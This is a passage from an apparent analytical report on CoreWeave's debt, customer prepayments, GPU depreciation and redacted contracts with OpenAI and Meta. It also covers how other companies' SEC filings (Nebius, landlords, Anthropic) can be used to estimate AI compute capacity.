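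At almost the same time, lenders were negotiating a yield of 7 to 7.5% on the loan for Meta's equipment, while Meta's five-year notes paid 5.85%. Investors wanted only a little more than Meta's rate when they had a claim on Meta's contract and the chips, but more than twice as much when they had to rely on CoreWeave as a whole. The bond prices are evidence that investors doubted the company's finances, but poor evidence that its GPUs were idle, since revenue grew by more than $1 billion in the third quarter.

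CoreWeave nevertheless changed its fundraising plans. Agrawal, the finance chief, said the company did not intend to sell more unsecured parent-level debt at current yields through 2027. Dina reported that Agrawal expected the parent company to take on less than $5 billion of new debt of any kind over that period.

### Customers and Nvidia as sources of money

CoreWeave intends to replace much of this borrowing with customer prepayments. Its managers told investors that customers had prepaid at least part of the contract value on 70% of the deals signed in 2026, and all of it on some. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that prepayments added $3.5 billion to operating cash in the first nine months of the year. Intrator expected roughly $9 billion over the following three months, more than twice that amount.

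Global Data Center Hub describes customers as a second source of funding that is becoming as central as lenders. Large technology companies can pay for their data centers out of operating cash, while CoreWeave has to raise outside money for the same chips and power. When Meta or OpenAI pays early, it provides some of the money that CoreWeave would otherwise have to borrow.

An advance payment is stronger evidence that a customer wants the capacity than a signed contract alone, but it is sometimes refundable. The agreements with OpenAI and Meta allow refunds of prepaid fees after long delays that neither side could prevent. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave moved $1.9 billion of prepaid money out of deferred revenue because the contracts had become cancellable. It had made a similar move of $1.3 billion in the first quarter. Cape Fear Advisors found that the company had not disclosed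 any refund or termination, so these customers may only have gained an option to cancel that they have not used.

Nvidia is CoreWeave's supplier and shareholder, and has promised to buy its unsold capacity, which reassures lenders. In April 2026 it owned about 47.2 million CoreWeave shares, or 10.7% of the publicly traded class. It had bought almost half of them in January for $2 billion. Critics of such deals point out that the money can return to Nvidia as payment for GPUs. But $2 billion is only about 5% of the $37 billion to $39 billion that CoreWeave expected to spend on equipment and buildings in 2026.

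Credit from suppliers has grown faster. CoreWeave owed about $1.0 billion in equipment and software financing at the end of 2025, and by September 2026 it owed $6.9 billion in vendor financing that the parent had to repay. The 2025 accounts label most of the earlier amount as financing from "OEMs" (original equipment manufacturers), usually server makers such as Dell. The totals do not show how much of the credit, if any, came from Nvidia. Intrator named Nvidia among the hardware partners he expected to help fund 2027, so its financing role may grow and become easier to see.

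### How long does a GPU last?

The value of the lenders' collateral depends on how long the chips can earn money, which CoreWeave assumes is six years. Accountants spread the cost of equipment over its expected life, so this assumption affects CoreWeave's reported profit but not its cash. A $36,000 GPU adds $6,000 a year to expenses over six years, or $9,000 a year over four.

In January 2023, CoreWeave began depreciating its technology equipment over six years instead of five. It attributed the change to better hardware, software and data center design. The change cut its expenses that year by only $20 million because the fleet was small, but by the end of 2025 the company had $20.9 billion of technology equipment. *CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated* compares its policy with that of Nebius, another listed neocloud, which assumes four years. On a fleet of that size, using four years instead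 of six would add about $1.7 billion a year to depreciation, or $435 million a quarter. That would have turned CoreWeave's operating income of $207 million in the third quarter of 2026 into a loss, even before counting the equipment it had added since the end of 2025.

Critics argue that a six-year useful life is too long because Nvidia releases much better chips every year or two. The first customer pays for the GPU during its contract, but CoreWeave then has to find someone who will rent an old chip at a worthwhile price. The company accepts part of this argument in its risk factors, where it warns that it may be unable to redeploy equipment after a contract ends and cannot guarantee its estimates of useful life.

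CoreWeave's defense is that old and new chips will work side by side. Intrator's letter to shareholders described a buildout spanning four generations of Nvidia chips, from Ampere to the forthcoming Rubin. CoreWeave has also said that it moves older GPUs to inference (running finished models), which often needs less powerful hardware than training. The price increases of mid-2026 support this defense, because they applied to all of the company's products. But they came during a shortage, when most of its Hopper chips were less than three years old. Neither side can yet test the assumption on the chips that made up most of CoreWeave's fleet when it went public.

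The loans contain some independent evidence on the question. DDTL 5.5 lasts about five years, while the customer contracts behind it average about three (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*). Its lenders must believe the GPUs will still earn money after the first contracts end. They also asked for a margin of 5.5 points and would finance only 70% of the cost, compared with 2.25 points and 90% for DDTL 4.0. Weaker customers may explain some of that gap, but the lenders probably also wanted compensation for the risk of renting out older chips.

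For an outsider estimating compute, when CoreWeave actually retires its GPUs matters more than how it accounts for them. The equipment total includes chips of every age, so an estimate based on it will be too high if CoreWeave takes old GPUs out of service but keeps them on its books.

### What the lenders can see

CoreWeave gives its lenders much more detailed and frequent information than it gives shareholders. Under DDTL 3.0, the lead banks received a financial model of the cash CoreWeave expected from OpenAI's order. A CoreWeave officer had to certify that each monthly construction update was accurate, and the company had to try to get confirmation from a consultant working at the site. Shareholders learn about construction mainly from quarterly reports and calls.

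CoreWeave also needs consent from a lead bank that still holds more than half of its original share of the loan before it changes the OpenAI order in a way that matters to lenders. Such a bank would know that OpenAI was taking less capacity, or taking it later, before the change took effect. The public might see only a small change in the backlog months later, or might never notice.

Lenders can probably work out the number of GPUs, too. The amount a subsidiary may borrow depends on what its servers cost and how much they have depreciated, so lenders need those figures each time it draws money. With a list of servers and their prices, outsiders could answer most of the questions they now try to settle by estimating power and average cost.

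They can also learn where the chips are. In CoreWeave's *Third Amendment to Credit Agreement* (2026), which dates from February 2025 and concerns DDTL 2.0, the company promised the lenders a "perfection certificate", a signed statement about a borrower and its property that lenders use to register their claims correctly. The amendment deals with subsidiaries in Spain, the United Kingdom and Sweden, and with any GPU servers that the parent held in Sweden. The amendment is a rare public hint about where the equipment behind a particular loan is, but the certificate itself is private.

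The signature pages of that amendment list more than a dozen Blackstone funds and a life insurer, American General, so investment funds and insurers, as well as banks, have access to some of this information. Cape Fear Advisors found that CoreWeave had left the percentage repayment schedules out of every loan agreement it filed. The public copy of the DDTL 3.0 amendment also lacks the two construction schedules that the monthly updates were supposed to revise. On the first page of that copy, CoreWeave states that the information it removed is not material and that publishing it would probably harm its ability to compete.

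## What do the published customer contracts show and withhold?

CoreWeave has also filed the master services agreements, or general contracts, that it signed with its largest customers. By early 2026 it had published five: two with OpenAI, one with Meta, and almost certainly one each with Microsoft and Nvidia.

CoreWeave seems to have published the Microsoft agreement first. Law Insider's *0001193125-25-044231 Sample Contracts*, a database list of the exhibits to the S-1 of 3 March 2025, includes only one customer agreement and does not name the customer. OpenAI signed its first agreement four days after that filing, and CoreWeave did not publish the Meta agreement until September. Microsoft was by far the largest customer at the time, so CoreWeave would have had to file its contract.

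### The rules on leaving things out

A company that files a material contract may black out terms without the SEC's approval if they are not material and are of a type the company treats as private or confidential. Until 2019, companies had to apply for "confidential treatment" and justify each deletion to SEC staff in advance. The SEC then let companies decide for themselves, at first only where publication would probably cause competitive harm. It dropped that condition in a rule it adopted in 2020.

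The company must put a notice on the first page of the exhibit and mark each redaction with brackets. SEC staff can still ask for the full text and the reasons for the redactions, and can make the company file a fuller version if those reasons do not persuade them.

A separate rule lets a company leave out schedules and other attachments if they contain nothing material to an investment decision that it has not disclosed elsewhere. The company must identify what it left out and give the SEC copies on request. In the exhibit index of its *Form 10-K* (2026), CoreWeave marks all five master services agreements as both partly blacked out and missing attachments.

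Both rules judge materiality by what matters to investors, so a company may be able to leave out a chip count that would matter a great deal to a government.

### What is missing

Most of what CoreWeave blacked out in its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, is legal and commercial detail. It removed the caps on each side's liability, the payment period, the late payment charge and the time allowed for fixing a breach. It also removed the names of the subcontractors OpenAI had approved. Some of these subcontractors probably run data centers, because the definition of a security incident mentions subcontractors' facilities. CoreWeave also removed the liability caps and many notice periods from its December 2023 *Master Services Agreement* with Meta.

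The chips, prices and sites belong in other documents, so they are not in the redacted text. Both agreements define reserved capacity as the exclusive use of "a specified amount and type of compute configuration" that the parties set out in an order form, which also sets the fees. BamSEC's *CoreWeave Inc*, a list of the company's filed contracts up to spring 2026, includes master services agreements, loans and share transactions, but no exhibit titled "order form".

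The public copies of the OpenAI and Meta agreements also leave out the attachments and give only their titles. The OpenAI copy ends with a page of titles, including the acceptable use policy and the security standards, and the Meta copy ends with eight titles.

These gaps make the public text less reliable than it looks. In both contracts, the order form prevails over the master services agreement if they conflict, and in OpenAI's the attachments also prevail over the main text. A public clause may therefore have an exception in a document that only the parties have seen. The text can also go out of date. In the copy on Boardroom Alpha, a website that reproduces SEC filings, the loan amendment that links a cluster to OpenAI mentions an "Amendment #1" to OpenAI's March 2025 agreement, but CoreWeave blacked out the date.

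Readers can partly fill some of the gaps from other clauses. CoreWeave removed the list of claims for which OpenAI must compensate it, but the liability clause describes two of them: intellectual property infringement, and use of the service that is unlawful or violates the acceptable use policy.

The name of another contract also seems to be missing in several places, such as between "this Agreement" and "any Order Form" in the definition of confidential information. Nearby clauses refer to "mutually agreed development activities" and to parts of CoreWeave's systems that follow OpenAI's specifications, so the unnamed contract may concern joint technical work. If it does, OpenAI is helping to design some of the infrastructure it rents.

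### What CoreWeave may see of OpenAI's work

OpenAI runs its own software on the bare-metal servers it rents and is solely responsible for whatever it installs there. CoreWeave maintains the machines, the network and the buildings.

The agreement protects all "information, documents, images, files or materials" that OpenAI uploads, creates or stores on the servers. This wording is broad enough to cover training data, code and finished models. CoreWeave may access or disclose this material only as far as necessary to comply with the law, a subpoena, a law enforcement demand or a legally binding demand from a regulator with authority over CoreWeave. CoreWeave must first notify OpenAI in writing and help it seek a protective order, which would limit who could see the material.

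Under the OpenAI agreement, CoreWeave also has "no obligation (or right)" to examine the data for information that is subject to legal requirements. The words in brackets are unusual. The Meta agreement disclaims the obligation without mentioning a right, as does another filed agreement that Law Insider's *Common use of Processed Customer Data Clause in Contracts* quotes without naming the customer. Cloud companies like to disclaim the obligation because they then do not have to police what customers store. Adding "or right" means that CoreWeave may not examine the data for such information even if it wants to.

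CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI lets it collect statistics about its own performance, such as uptime, response times, error rates, security events and capacity utilization. Capacity utilization is the most useful of these for oversight. But the statistics must not be detailed enough to reveal OpenAI's data or confidential information, which is defined to include what one side learns by "inspection or observation". If utilization statistics revealed the timing of a training run, OpenAI could argue that CoreWeave was not allowed to compile them.

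Law Insider's *Common use of Aggregate Statistics Clause in Contracts* found the same limit on statistics in three filed CoreWeave agreements. This is weak evidence that other customers have negotiated the limit, because CoreWeave appears to have filed the May 2025 OpenAI agreement twice, and the third filing could be OpenAI's agreement from March.

CoreWeave must also follow a "zero retention policy" for OpenAI's data, subject to applicable law. A year after OpenAI trained a model, an investigator would probably find nothing about it on CoreWeave's systems unless a law had required CoreWeave to keep records.

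### When CoreWeave may cut off service

CoreWeave may suspend OpenAI's service for only six reasons. It may do so when a court or law enforcement order expressly requires it, or when a regulator with authority over CoreWeave or its affiliates makes a legally binding demand. The other four reasons are outages both companies have agreed to, events beyond CoreWeave's control, OpenAI's failure to pay undisputed bills, and a request from OpenAI under the security standards.

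Neither an informal government request nor a binding demand from an agency with authority over OpenAI but not CoreWeave would be enough to justify a suspension. CoreWeave must notify OpenAI immediately unless the law forbids it. If a court or law enforcement order causes the suspension, CoreWeave must also cooperate if OpenAI wants to challenge the order.

CoreWeave would usually bear the cost of a suspension. As an exception to the take-or-pay principle, OpenAI does not have to pay for service it misses during a suspension, unless an official order or demand caused the suspension and OpenAI's breach was the only reason for it. The agreement also counts "government actions or restrictions" among the events beyond a party's control. If such an event stops service for 30 days in a row, OpenAI may end the affected order and recover its unused prepaid fees. CoreWeave therefore has a strong financial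 reason to check that a government order binds it before it turns anything off.

If OpenAI or one of its users breaks the law with CoreWeave's machines, or violates the acceptable use policy, CoreWeave "shall not have the right to terminate" the contract over it. CoreWeave's only remedy is to have OpenAI cover claims that third parties bring. OpenAI's liability for these claims has no cap, which gives it some reason to be careful, but it applies only if an injured third party brings a claim.

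Suppose CoreWeave's staff noticed signs that someone was using OpenAI's capacity to attack other companies' networks. They could warn OpenAI, which would then have to make reasonable efforts to cut off the user responsible. They could not suspend the service on suspicion, and CoreWeave would risk breaching the agreement if it volunteered OpenAI's confidential information to the police. An employee might be freer to speak than the company, because US trade secret law protects individuals who report suspected crimes to the government in confidence.

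CoreWeave cannot end the contract over how OpenAI uses the chips. However, it needs OpenAI's approval to use OpenAI's name in publicity. Any breach of that clause counts as a material breach, and OpenAI can terminate the contract if CoreWeave does not fix it.

### The Meta agreement

Meta's agreement leaves CoreWeave with more control.

| Subject | OpenAI, May 2025 | Meta, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
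| Service | Bare-metal servers | Infrastructure, platform and container services |
| Access to customer data | Only when the law requires it | Also when necessary to provide the service |
| Usage statistics | CoreWeave's own performance | Meta's use of the service as well |
| Suspension for security reasons | Only at OpenAI's request | At CoreWeave's "sole discretion" |
| Unlawful use | CoreWeave may not terminate | A breach that can lead to termination |

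CoreWeave can use its "sole discretion" to suspend service only for emergency maintenance, to protect the security or integrity of its network and hardware, or when the authorities require it. It could cut off a Meta workload for damaging its network, but not because it considered the model dangerous.

The Meta agreement is less consistent about contact with governments. One clause lets CoreWeave access and disclose information to a government body to investigate credible security risks or deal with fraud, with notice to Meta where the law allows. Another requires CoreWeave to get Meta's written approval before telling anyone, including regulators, about a security incident or matters concerning Meta's data, with exceptions only for legal requirements. A cautious lawyer would probably advise CoreWeave to ask Meta first, so the right to approach a government may be of little use in practice.

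Part of the difference between the agreements comes from the service, since a company that rents out bare metal has less need to look at what runs on it. Bargaining power probably explains more of it. Meta's agreement refers to policies on CoreWeave's website and looks much like a standard form with changes. OpenAI was already set to become one of CoreWeave's largest customers when it signed, and many clauses in its agreement read as though OpenAI's lawyers wrote them.

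### What CoreWeave could tell a regulator

If a regulator simply asked CoreWeave for help, the company could say very little about OpenAI, because the terms of their agreement and the order forms are confidential. The agreement's existence was also confidential until CoreWeave disclosed it.

A binding legal demand would change this almost completely. CoreWeave could then hand over its utilization figures, its records of where the machines are and when they started running, and the order forms, which give the types and quantities of chips. It might also know early that OpenAI was in financial trouble, since OpenAI must warn CoreWeave if it expects to be unable to pay its bills within the next four months. CoreWeave could disclose only what its lawyers thought necessary and would have to notify OpenAI where the law allowed, so a regulator that wanted to keep an inquiry secret would need legal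 power to forbid the notice.

Even with legal power, a regulator cannot obtain records that CoreWeave never made. A cluster with the computing power of 50,000 H100s, running for 90 days at 40% of its theoretical speed, would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, using the 8-bit speed in Epoch AI's chip comparisons. A regulator could closely estimate that total from CoreWeave's chip counts and utilization figures, but those figures would not show whether OpenAI had trained one very large model, trained several smaller ones, or answered ChatGPT users' questions. To find out, the regulator would have to ask OpenAI or order CoreWeave to examine the servers.

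A law could instead require CoreWeave to collect more information from the start. The clause on statistics, unlike those on data access and suspension, has no exception for legal requirements, but a private contract would not excuse CoreWeave for breaking the law. The law would have to state clearly what providers must record, because a general duty to cooperate would leave room for argument.

The agreements also show that CoreWeave needs to know little about the people using its machines. OpenAI promises that it has identified itself accurately, that it complies with US sanctions, and that, to its knowledge, it has given no false information about its users. OpenAI may use the capacity to serve its own customers, and its affiliates may also place orders.

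### Why some contracts are filed and others only announced

CoreWeave has to file only the sales contracts on which it substantially depends, so the size of a customer's orders largely determines whether its contract becomes public. CoreWeave published its 2023 agreement with Meta only on 30 September 2025, when it announced Meta's first very large order. Its arrangement with Nvidia also dates from 2023. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) reported that CoreWeave described it in a regulatory filing in September 2025.

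CoreWeave disclosed its May 2025 agreement with OpenAI in stages. On its earnings call that month, it mentioned a $4 billion deal with an unnamed enterprise AI company. Fortune reported that CoreWeave named OpenAI in a filing the next day. CoreWeave did not publish the agreement itself until 25 September. By then, OpenAI had apparently placed a second, larger order under it.

CoreWeave may not put the terms of their contract in an SEC filing without OpenAI's written consent, which OpenAI may not unreasonably withhold. A refusal would be hard to call reasonable when the law requires the filing. The clause probably has more effect on the redactions, because OpenAI can ask CoreWeave to remove particular terms before consenting.

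Once a master services agreement is public, CoreWeave can announce later orders in a few lines. Boardroom Alpha summarizes the 8-K on Meta's April 2026 order as a new order form under the existing agreement, with termination for cause. Investors learned the order's value and end date, but not how many chips Meta would get. Arguably, an order of that size is itself a contract on which CoreWeave depends. Under their own definitions, both agreements also include all their order forms, so the filed texts are incomplete.

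CoreWeave announced its Anthropic contract in the same month but published even less about it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026) quoted Intrator calling it a "multibillion-dollar contract". CoreWeave may well have decided that it did not depend on this contract. A $4 billion order equaled about 13% of its backlog in mid-2025 but only 3% by September 2026, so CoreWeave can keep larger contracts private as it grows.

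Interviews sometimes reveal more about the hardware than the filed contracts do. Intrator said that Anthropic's capacity would include several kinds of Nvidia chips at US data centers. He also said that Meta would get Nvidia's GB300 systems under its 2025 order, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Inks $14 Billion Meta Deal, Highlighting AI Demand* (2025). Under their agreement, CoreWeave may not make public announcements about Meta, except to use its name and logo in a customer list, so Meta presumably gave permission for the interview.

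## What do other companies' filings add?

Several of CoreWeave's competitors, landlords and customers are also listed companies, and they sometimes disclose information that CoreWeave does not. For example, a landlord may publish the location and capacity of a data center that CoreWeave reports only as part of a total, and a customer may publish how much it owes to suppliers that have never named it as a customer.

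### Other listed sellers of compute

Nebius, based in Amsterdam, is the listed neocloud most like CoreWeave. It is what remained of Yandex, the Russian internet company, after Yandex sold its Russian businesses in 2024. Nebius reports to the SEC as a "foreign private issuer", so it files an annual report on Form 20-F and submits most other news on Form 6-K, such as the change of auditor in Nebius' *Form 6-K* (2026).

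Foreign issuers such as Nebius have lighter reporting duties than CoreWeave. On a 6-K, they mostly have to pass on what they already publish at home, send to shareholders or give to their stock exchanges. The SEC does not require Nebius to report every quarter, but the company publishes quarterly results under US accounting rules, so readers can compare them with CoreWeave's.

IREN began as a bitcoin miner and now also rents out GPUs. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also owns the AI developer xAI and rents computing capacity to Anthropic. SpaceX went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The table gives each company's main known contracts. Most of the Nebius figures come from *Neoclouds*, an industry analysis by Measured AI (2026). The SpaceX figures come from Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*,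 which cites SpaceX's S-1.

| Company | Customers and contract value | GPUs or power | Examples of borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius | Microsoft, $17.4 billion (September 2025); Meta, about $3 billion (November 2025) and up to $27 billion (March 2026) | 4 GW of contracted power (November 2026) | $4 billion of convertible notes (March 2026); $775 million loan secured on GPUs (July 2026) |
| IREN | Microsoft, about $9.7 billion (November 2025) | 200 MW for computing equipment at Childress, Texas | $1 billion of convertible notes (October 2025) |
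| SpaceX | Anthropic, $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 (May 2026) | Capacity in two clusters, Colossus and Colossus II | – |

Nebius's Microsoft contract is easier to convert into an amount of compute than most of CoreWeave's, because its chip count has been reported. Nebius will supply more than 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in nine stages from a data center in Vineland, New Jersey. The contract's $17.4 billion, spread over five years, comes to at most about $4 per GPU-hour. At Epoch AI's figure of 2.22 kW per chip, 100,000 GB300s need about 222 MW, which fits within the site's planned 300 MW.

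Two months later, IREN sold Microsoft the same kind of chip for less per megawatt. Its contract is worth about $1.9 billion a year for 200 MW, or $9.7 million per megawatt. Nebius's contract is worth about $3.5 billion a year, which is $11.6 million per megawatt if Microsoft takes the whole site and $15.7 million if it takes only 222 MW. Prices then rose, and Nebius's managers told investors that four large contracts from the second quarter of 2026 would bring in $20 million to $25 million per megawatt, according to 金融界's *Nebius(NBIS.US)Q2电话会* (2026). Converting all these contracts into megawatts at a single price could easily produce estimates that are wrong by a factor of two.

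Contracted power is no better for comparing companies. In November 2025, Nebius expected to have contracted more than 2.5 GW by the end of 2026 but connected only 0.8 to 1 GW of that. By November 2026 it had already contracted 4 GW, more than CoreWeave's 3.7 GW in June. But its revenue in the third quarter was $981 million, about a quarter of CoreWeave's.

The headline values of Nebius's contracts also exceed its RPO. S&P Global (2026) counted more than $45 billion of long-term agreements in June, while RPO was about $37.5 billion at the end of that month, according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд и безубыточность* (2026). The larger Meta contract probably explains the difference. It includes $12 billion for dedicated capacity and a $15 billion option tied to capacity that Nebius has not sold to anyone else, most of which RPO probably excludes. Nebius (2025)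 announced the smaller Meta contract with its third-quarter results and mentioned no such condition.

Nebius's remaining performance obligations (RPO) rose by $1.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, to $38.7 billion. Adding the quarter's revenue gives about $2.2 billion of net new commitments. Yet Nebius reported in November that customers had signed more than $12 billion of contracts since the start of July. Unless it removed other contracts from RPO, most of the new ones must have been either signed after 30 September or left out of RPO. Nebius also postponed some capacity, including later stages of the New Jersey project, to the first half of 2027. Like CoreWeave a year earlier, it stressed that the customers' contracts remained in force.

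SpaceX's agreement with Anthropic is worth $1.25 billion a month, or about $45 billion over three years, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so the firm commitment at any time is closer to $4 billion. SpaceX did not give a chip count alongside the price. In May 2026, one-year H100 rentals cost about $2.65 an hour, according to an index that Measured AI cites. At that price, the monthly payment would rent about 650,000 H100s, roughly as much compute as CoreWeave's whole fleet provided at the end of 2025.

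SpaceX had not filed the agreement as a material contract when SEC staff reviewed its draft registration statement. On 29 May 2026, the staff wrote to ask what consideration the company had given to filing it. The letter, which the SEC published in July, revealed the omission but did not by itself make the contract public. By October, Anthropic had signed further deals with SpaceX that brought the total to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), which draws on Anthropic's S-1.

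### What landlords publish

CoreWeave rents almost all of its data centers. Many of the owners are former bitcoin miners that have large electricity connections and now lease powered buildings to neoclouds. Such a landlord may depend on one or two tenants for ten to twenty years. It would struggle to explain its prospects to investors without describing the lease, so it usually publishes the site, the number of megawatts leased and the tenant.

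| Landlord | Site | Capacity | Tenant | Guarantor of the rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific | Denton, Texas | 262 MW | CoreWeave | – |
| Galaxy | Helios, Dickens County, Texas | 526 MW | CoreWeave | – |
| Applied Digital | Ellendale, North Dakota | 400 MW (August 2025) | CoreWeave | – |
| TeraWulf | Hawesville, Kentucky | About 401 MW (July 2026) | Anthropic | – |
| Cipher | Barber Lake, Texas | 168 MW (September 2025) | Fluidstack | Google, up to $1.4 billion |
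| Ionic Digital | Ward County, Texas | 323 MW, including cooling | Nscale | Nvidia, up to $860 million |

Core Scientific leases CoreWeave about 590 MW across five sites, including Denton. Together, the Core Scientific, Galaxy and Applied Digital leases total about 1.5 GW, or 40% of the power CoreWeave had contracted by June 2026. These three landlords' filings are therefore enough to locate a large part of CoreWeave's present and future capacity.

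The guarantees exist because lenders do not want to finance a building that depends on a young private company's promise to pay, so a richer company that wants the data center built agrees to pay if the tenant does not. Google has done this at all five of Fluidstack's US sites, which total about 1.4 GW. This is evidence that Google has an interest in the capacity, but not that Google will use it. Anthropic named a Fluidstack company in its S-1 as a provider of data center services, so at least some of Fluidstack's work is for Anthropic.

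The Denton data center, which Core Scientific owns, is a good example of what a landlord can add. CoreWeave reports its active power as one figure for all its sites, and the loan agreement for OpenAI's "Phoenix 1" order does not give the cluster's address. According to Measured AI, about 130 MW of the 262 MW planned for Denton was ready by March 2026, with more than 50,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs (the family that includes the GB200 and GB300).

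At 2.09 to 2.22 kW per chip, 130 MW could power 59,000 to 62,000 of these GPUs, so the reported count is plausible. If each counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, 50,000 of them provide about 126,000, roughly a fifth of the middle estimate for CoreWeave's entire fleet three months earlier. At 262 MW, the site could power about 118,000 to 125,000 GPUs, or at least 300,000 H100-equivalents. A reader could not infer from CoreWeave's average of 20 MW per data center that it was building a cluster this large.

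The count also makes it more likely that Phoenix 1 is at Denton. The loan for Phoenix 1 would pay for an estimated 58,000 to 74,000 GPUs, and Denton had more than 50,000 in March and was still growing. But the finished site has room for about twice as many GPUs as the loan seems to cover, so the building probably houses a second order too.

Galaxy's figures also help estimate how much of CoreWeave's contracted power might reach computers. Galaxy lists 800 MW of gross power for Helios and 526 MW for computing equipment, so the site's total supply is about one and a half times what the computers can use. It is unclear from CoreWeave's published totals whether they include this overhead. If its 3.7 GW of contracted power were a gross figure and every site resembled Helios, about 2.4 GW would reach computers.

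Ionic's lease identifies almost every company in the chain. Ionic owns the site in Ward County, Nscale rents it, Nvidia guarantees the first five years of rent, and Microsoft buys the computing service. If Nscale becomes insolvent, Microsoft may take over the lease within 30 days. Nscale announced that it would install about 104,000 GB300s there, which would need about 231 MW for computing equipment. The original lease was for a total of 234 MW, which would leave almost nothing for cooling. A February 2026 amendment raised the total to 323 MW, which leaves 231 MW for computing equipment if overheads are as Measured AI assumes. Nscale may therefore be unable to run all 104,000 chips at full power until Ionic delivers the extra capacity, which Ionic expects to do in the second half of 2027.

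This source could easily disappear. CoreWeave tried to buy Core Scientific in 2024 and again in 2025, when it offered $9 billion in shares, but Core Scientific's shareholders voted the deal down. If they had accepted, Core Scientific would probably have stopped publishing separate reports, and Denton's figures would have become part of CoreWeave's totals. CoreWeave has also begun to own buildings, which have no outside landlord to report on them. It bought a facility in Kenilworth, New Jersey, for $322 million and expected to open its first self-built data center in late 2026.

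### What the buyers owe

Microsoft and Meta report the value of leases that have not yet started and of their other purchase commitments as company-wide totals. These totals combine their neocloud contracts with buildings, chips and goods unrelated to AI. Microsoft's $17.4 billion contract with Nebius is public because it was material to Nebius.

Microsoft discloses more as a seller than as a buyer. It reported $625 billion of RPO from business customers at the end of 2025, with OpenAI accounting for about 45%, or $281 billion. Oracle, which also supplies OpenAI, reported RPO of $523 billion at 30 November 2025. In the same quarterly report, it disclosed $248 billion of leases that had not yet started, almost all for data centers, so it still has to rent buildings for the compute it will sell.

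Anthropic gave a much fuller account when it went public. It filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026, amended it twice in November and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. Reports of its commitments ranged from about $540 billion to $900 billion because Anthropic disclosed several measures and updated them. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) gives the figures from the first version, and *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the later totals.

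| What Anthropic disclosed | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fixed or minimum purchase commitments, 30 June 2026 | About $265.6 billion |
| Leases signed but not yet started, 30 June 2026 | About $321.4 billion |
| Further minimum obligations from agreements after 30 June | About $245 billion |
| Google chips for 2028 to 2031, outside the commitments table | $125 billion to $150 billion |
| All purchase and lease obligations, earlier amendment | $895.4 billion |
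| All purchase and lease obligations, 10 November amendment | $900.9 billion |

The first four rows overlap, so adding them would count some amounts twice. Anthropic left the total blank in the October version. The best single figure is $900.9 billion, although a small part of it is for things other than computing and infrastructure.

Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026. Its compute expense in the second quarter was $5.6 billion, or about $22 billion a year, so it has committed to roughly triple that rate. About half of the $900.9 billion total falls before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

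Much of the later money is likely to go to buildings and electricity for chips that Anthropic has yet to choose. In the S-1, Anthropic described its strategy as "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). Some of its power and data center agreements last 20 years, while its chip leases from Broadcom last five. Under this approach, which it calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases the chips itself and pays partners to run the facilities, instead of renting a complete service from a cloud company.

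Anthropic Direct makes its commitments harder to convert into compute. At the rent Nscale pays in Ward County, $1 billion a year would lease empty buildings with more than 900 MW of power for computing equipment. At Nebius's mid-2026 prices, the same sum would rent only 40 to 50 MW of working GPUs. Nobody can convert the $900.9 billion into a credible number of chips without knowing how it is split between buildings, chips and finished cloud services.

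### Matching one customer across many filings

Outsiders knew a good deal about Anthropic's suppliers before it published any accounts. Cape Fear Advisors searched the SEC's database and found 999 filings that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, none of them by Anthropic. Most came from investment funds that held its shares, and a few came from companies that sold it compute.

Smaller sellers tended to disclose more. TeraWulf reported the site, length and megawatts of its lease, and SpaceX disclosed the monthly price. Amazon and Google had larger deals with Anthropic but included them in company-wide totals. Google's deal was reportedly for up to a million of its own AI chips and more than a gigawatt, but Google's accounts included it in a cloud backlog worth hundreds of billions of dollars. This follows from materiality, since a contract that determines whether TeraWulf succeeds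 or fails is a modest part of Google's business. As a result, filings are least specific about some of the largest blocks of compute.

Companies sometimes name a customer in a press release but not in their filings. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of the debt of a company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. In its 8-K, Broadcom wrote that the arrangement was for "a customer", but its press release named Anthropic. The amounts and partners match, which leaves little doubt that both documents describe the same deal. CoreWeave announced a contract with Anthropic in April, but Cape Fear Advisors found no mention of Anthropic in CoreWeave's SEC filings for 2026 up to July. The press valued the contract at about $6.8 billion, which would be about 5% of CoreWeave's September backlog.

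Matching a contract across two companies' filings works best when both give the same unusual amount, date or place. It is riskier when the contracts only have roughly the same size, because a neocloud with an unnamed customer and an AI developer with an unnamed supplier may both report $5 billion contracts that they signed with other companies.

Companies may also publish physical figures, such as chip counts, that no rule requires. Amazon disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips by early 2026. Epoch AI estimates that about 700,000 of them were at a campus in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. These two numbers give a better idea of Anthropic's compute than Amazon's backlog does, but Amazon is free to stop publishing its chip counts.

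### Counting the same machines more than once

Adding up the figures in these filings gives totals that are far too high. Suppose a neocloud rents a building with 100 MW for computers, fills it with GPUs, and leases the capacity to a hyperscaler for five years. The hyperscaler then resells it to an AI developer for 20% more. The table uses the Ward County rent and an illustrative price of $15 million a year per megawatt.

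| Where the cluster appears | What the entry measures | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord's future rent | Ten years of payments by the neocloud | $1.1 billion |
| Neocloud's backlog | Five years of sales to the hyperscaler | $7.5 billion |
| Hyperscaler's commitments | The same five years, as a cost | $7.5 billion |
| Hyperscaler's backlog | Five years of sales to the developer | $9.0 billion |
| AI developer's commitments | The same five years, as a cost | $9.0 billion |

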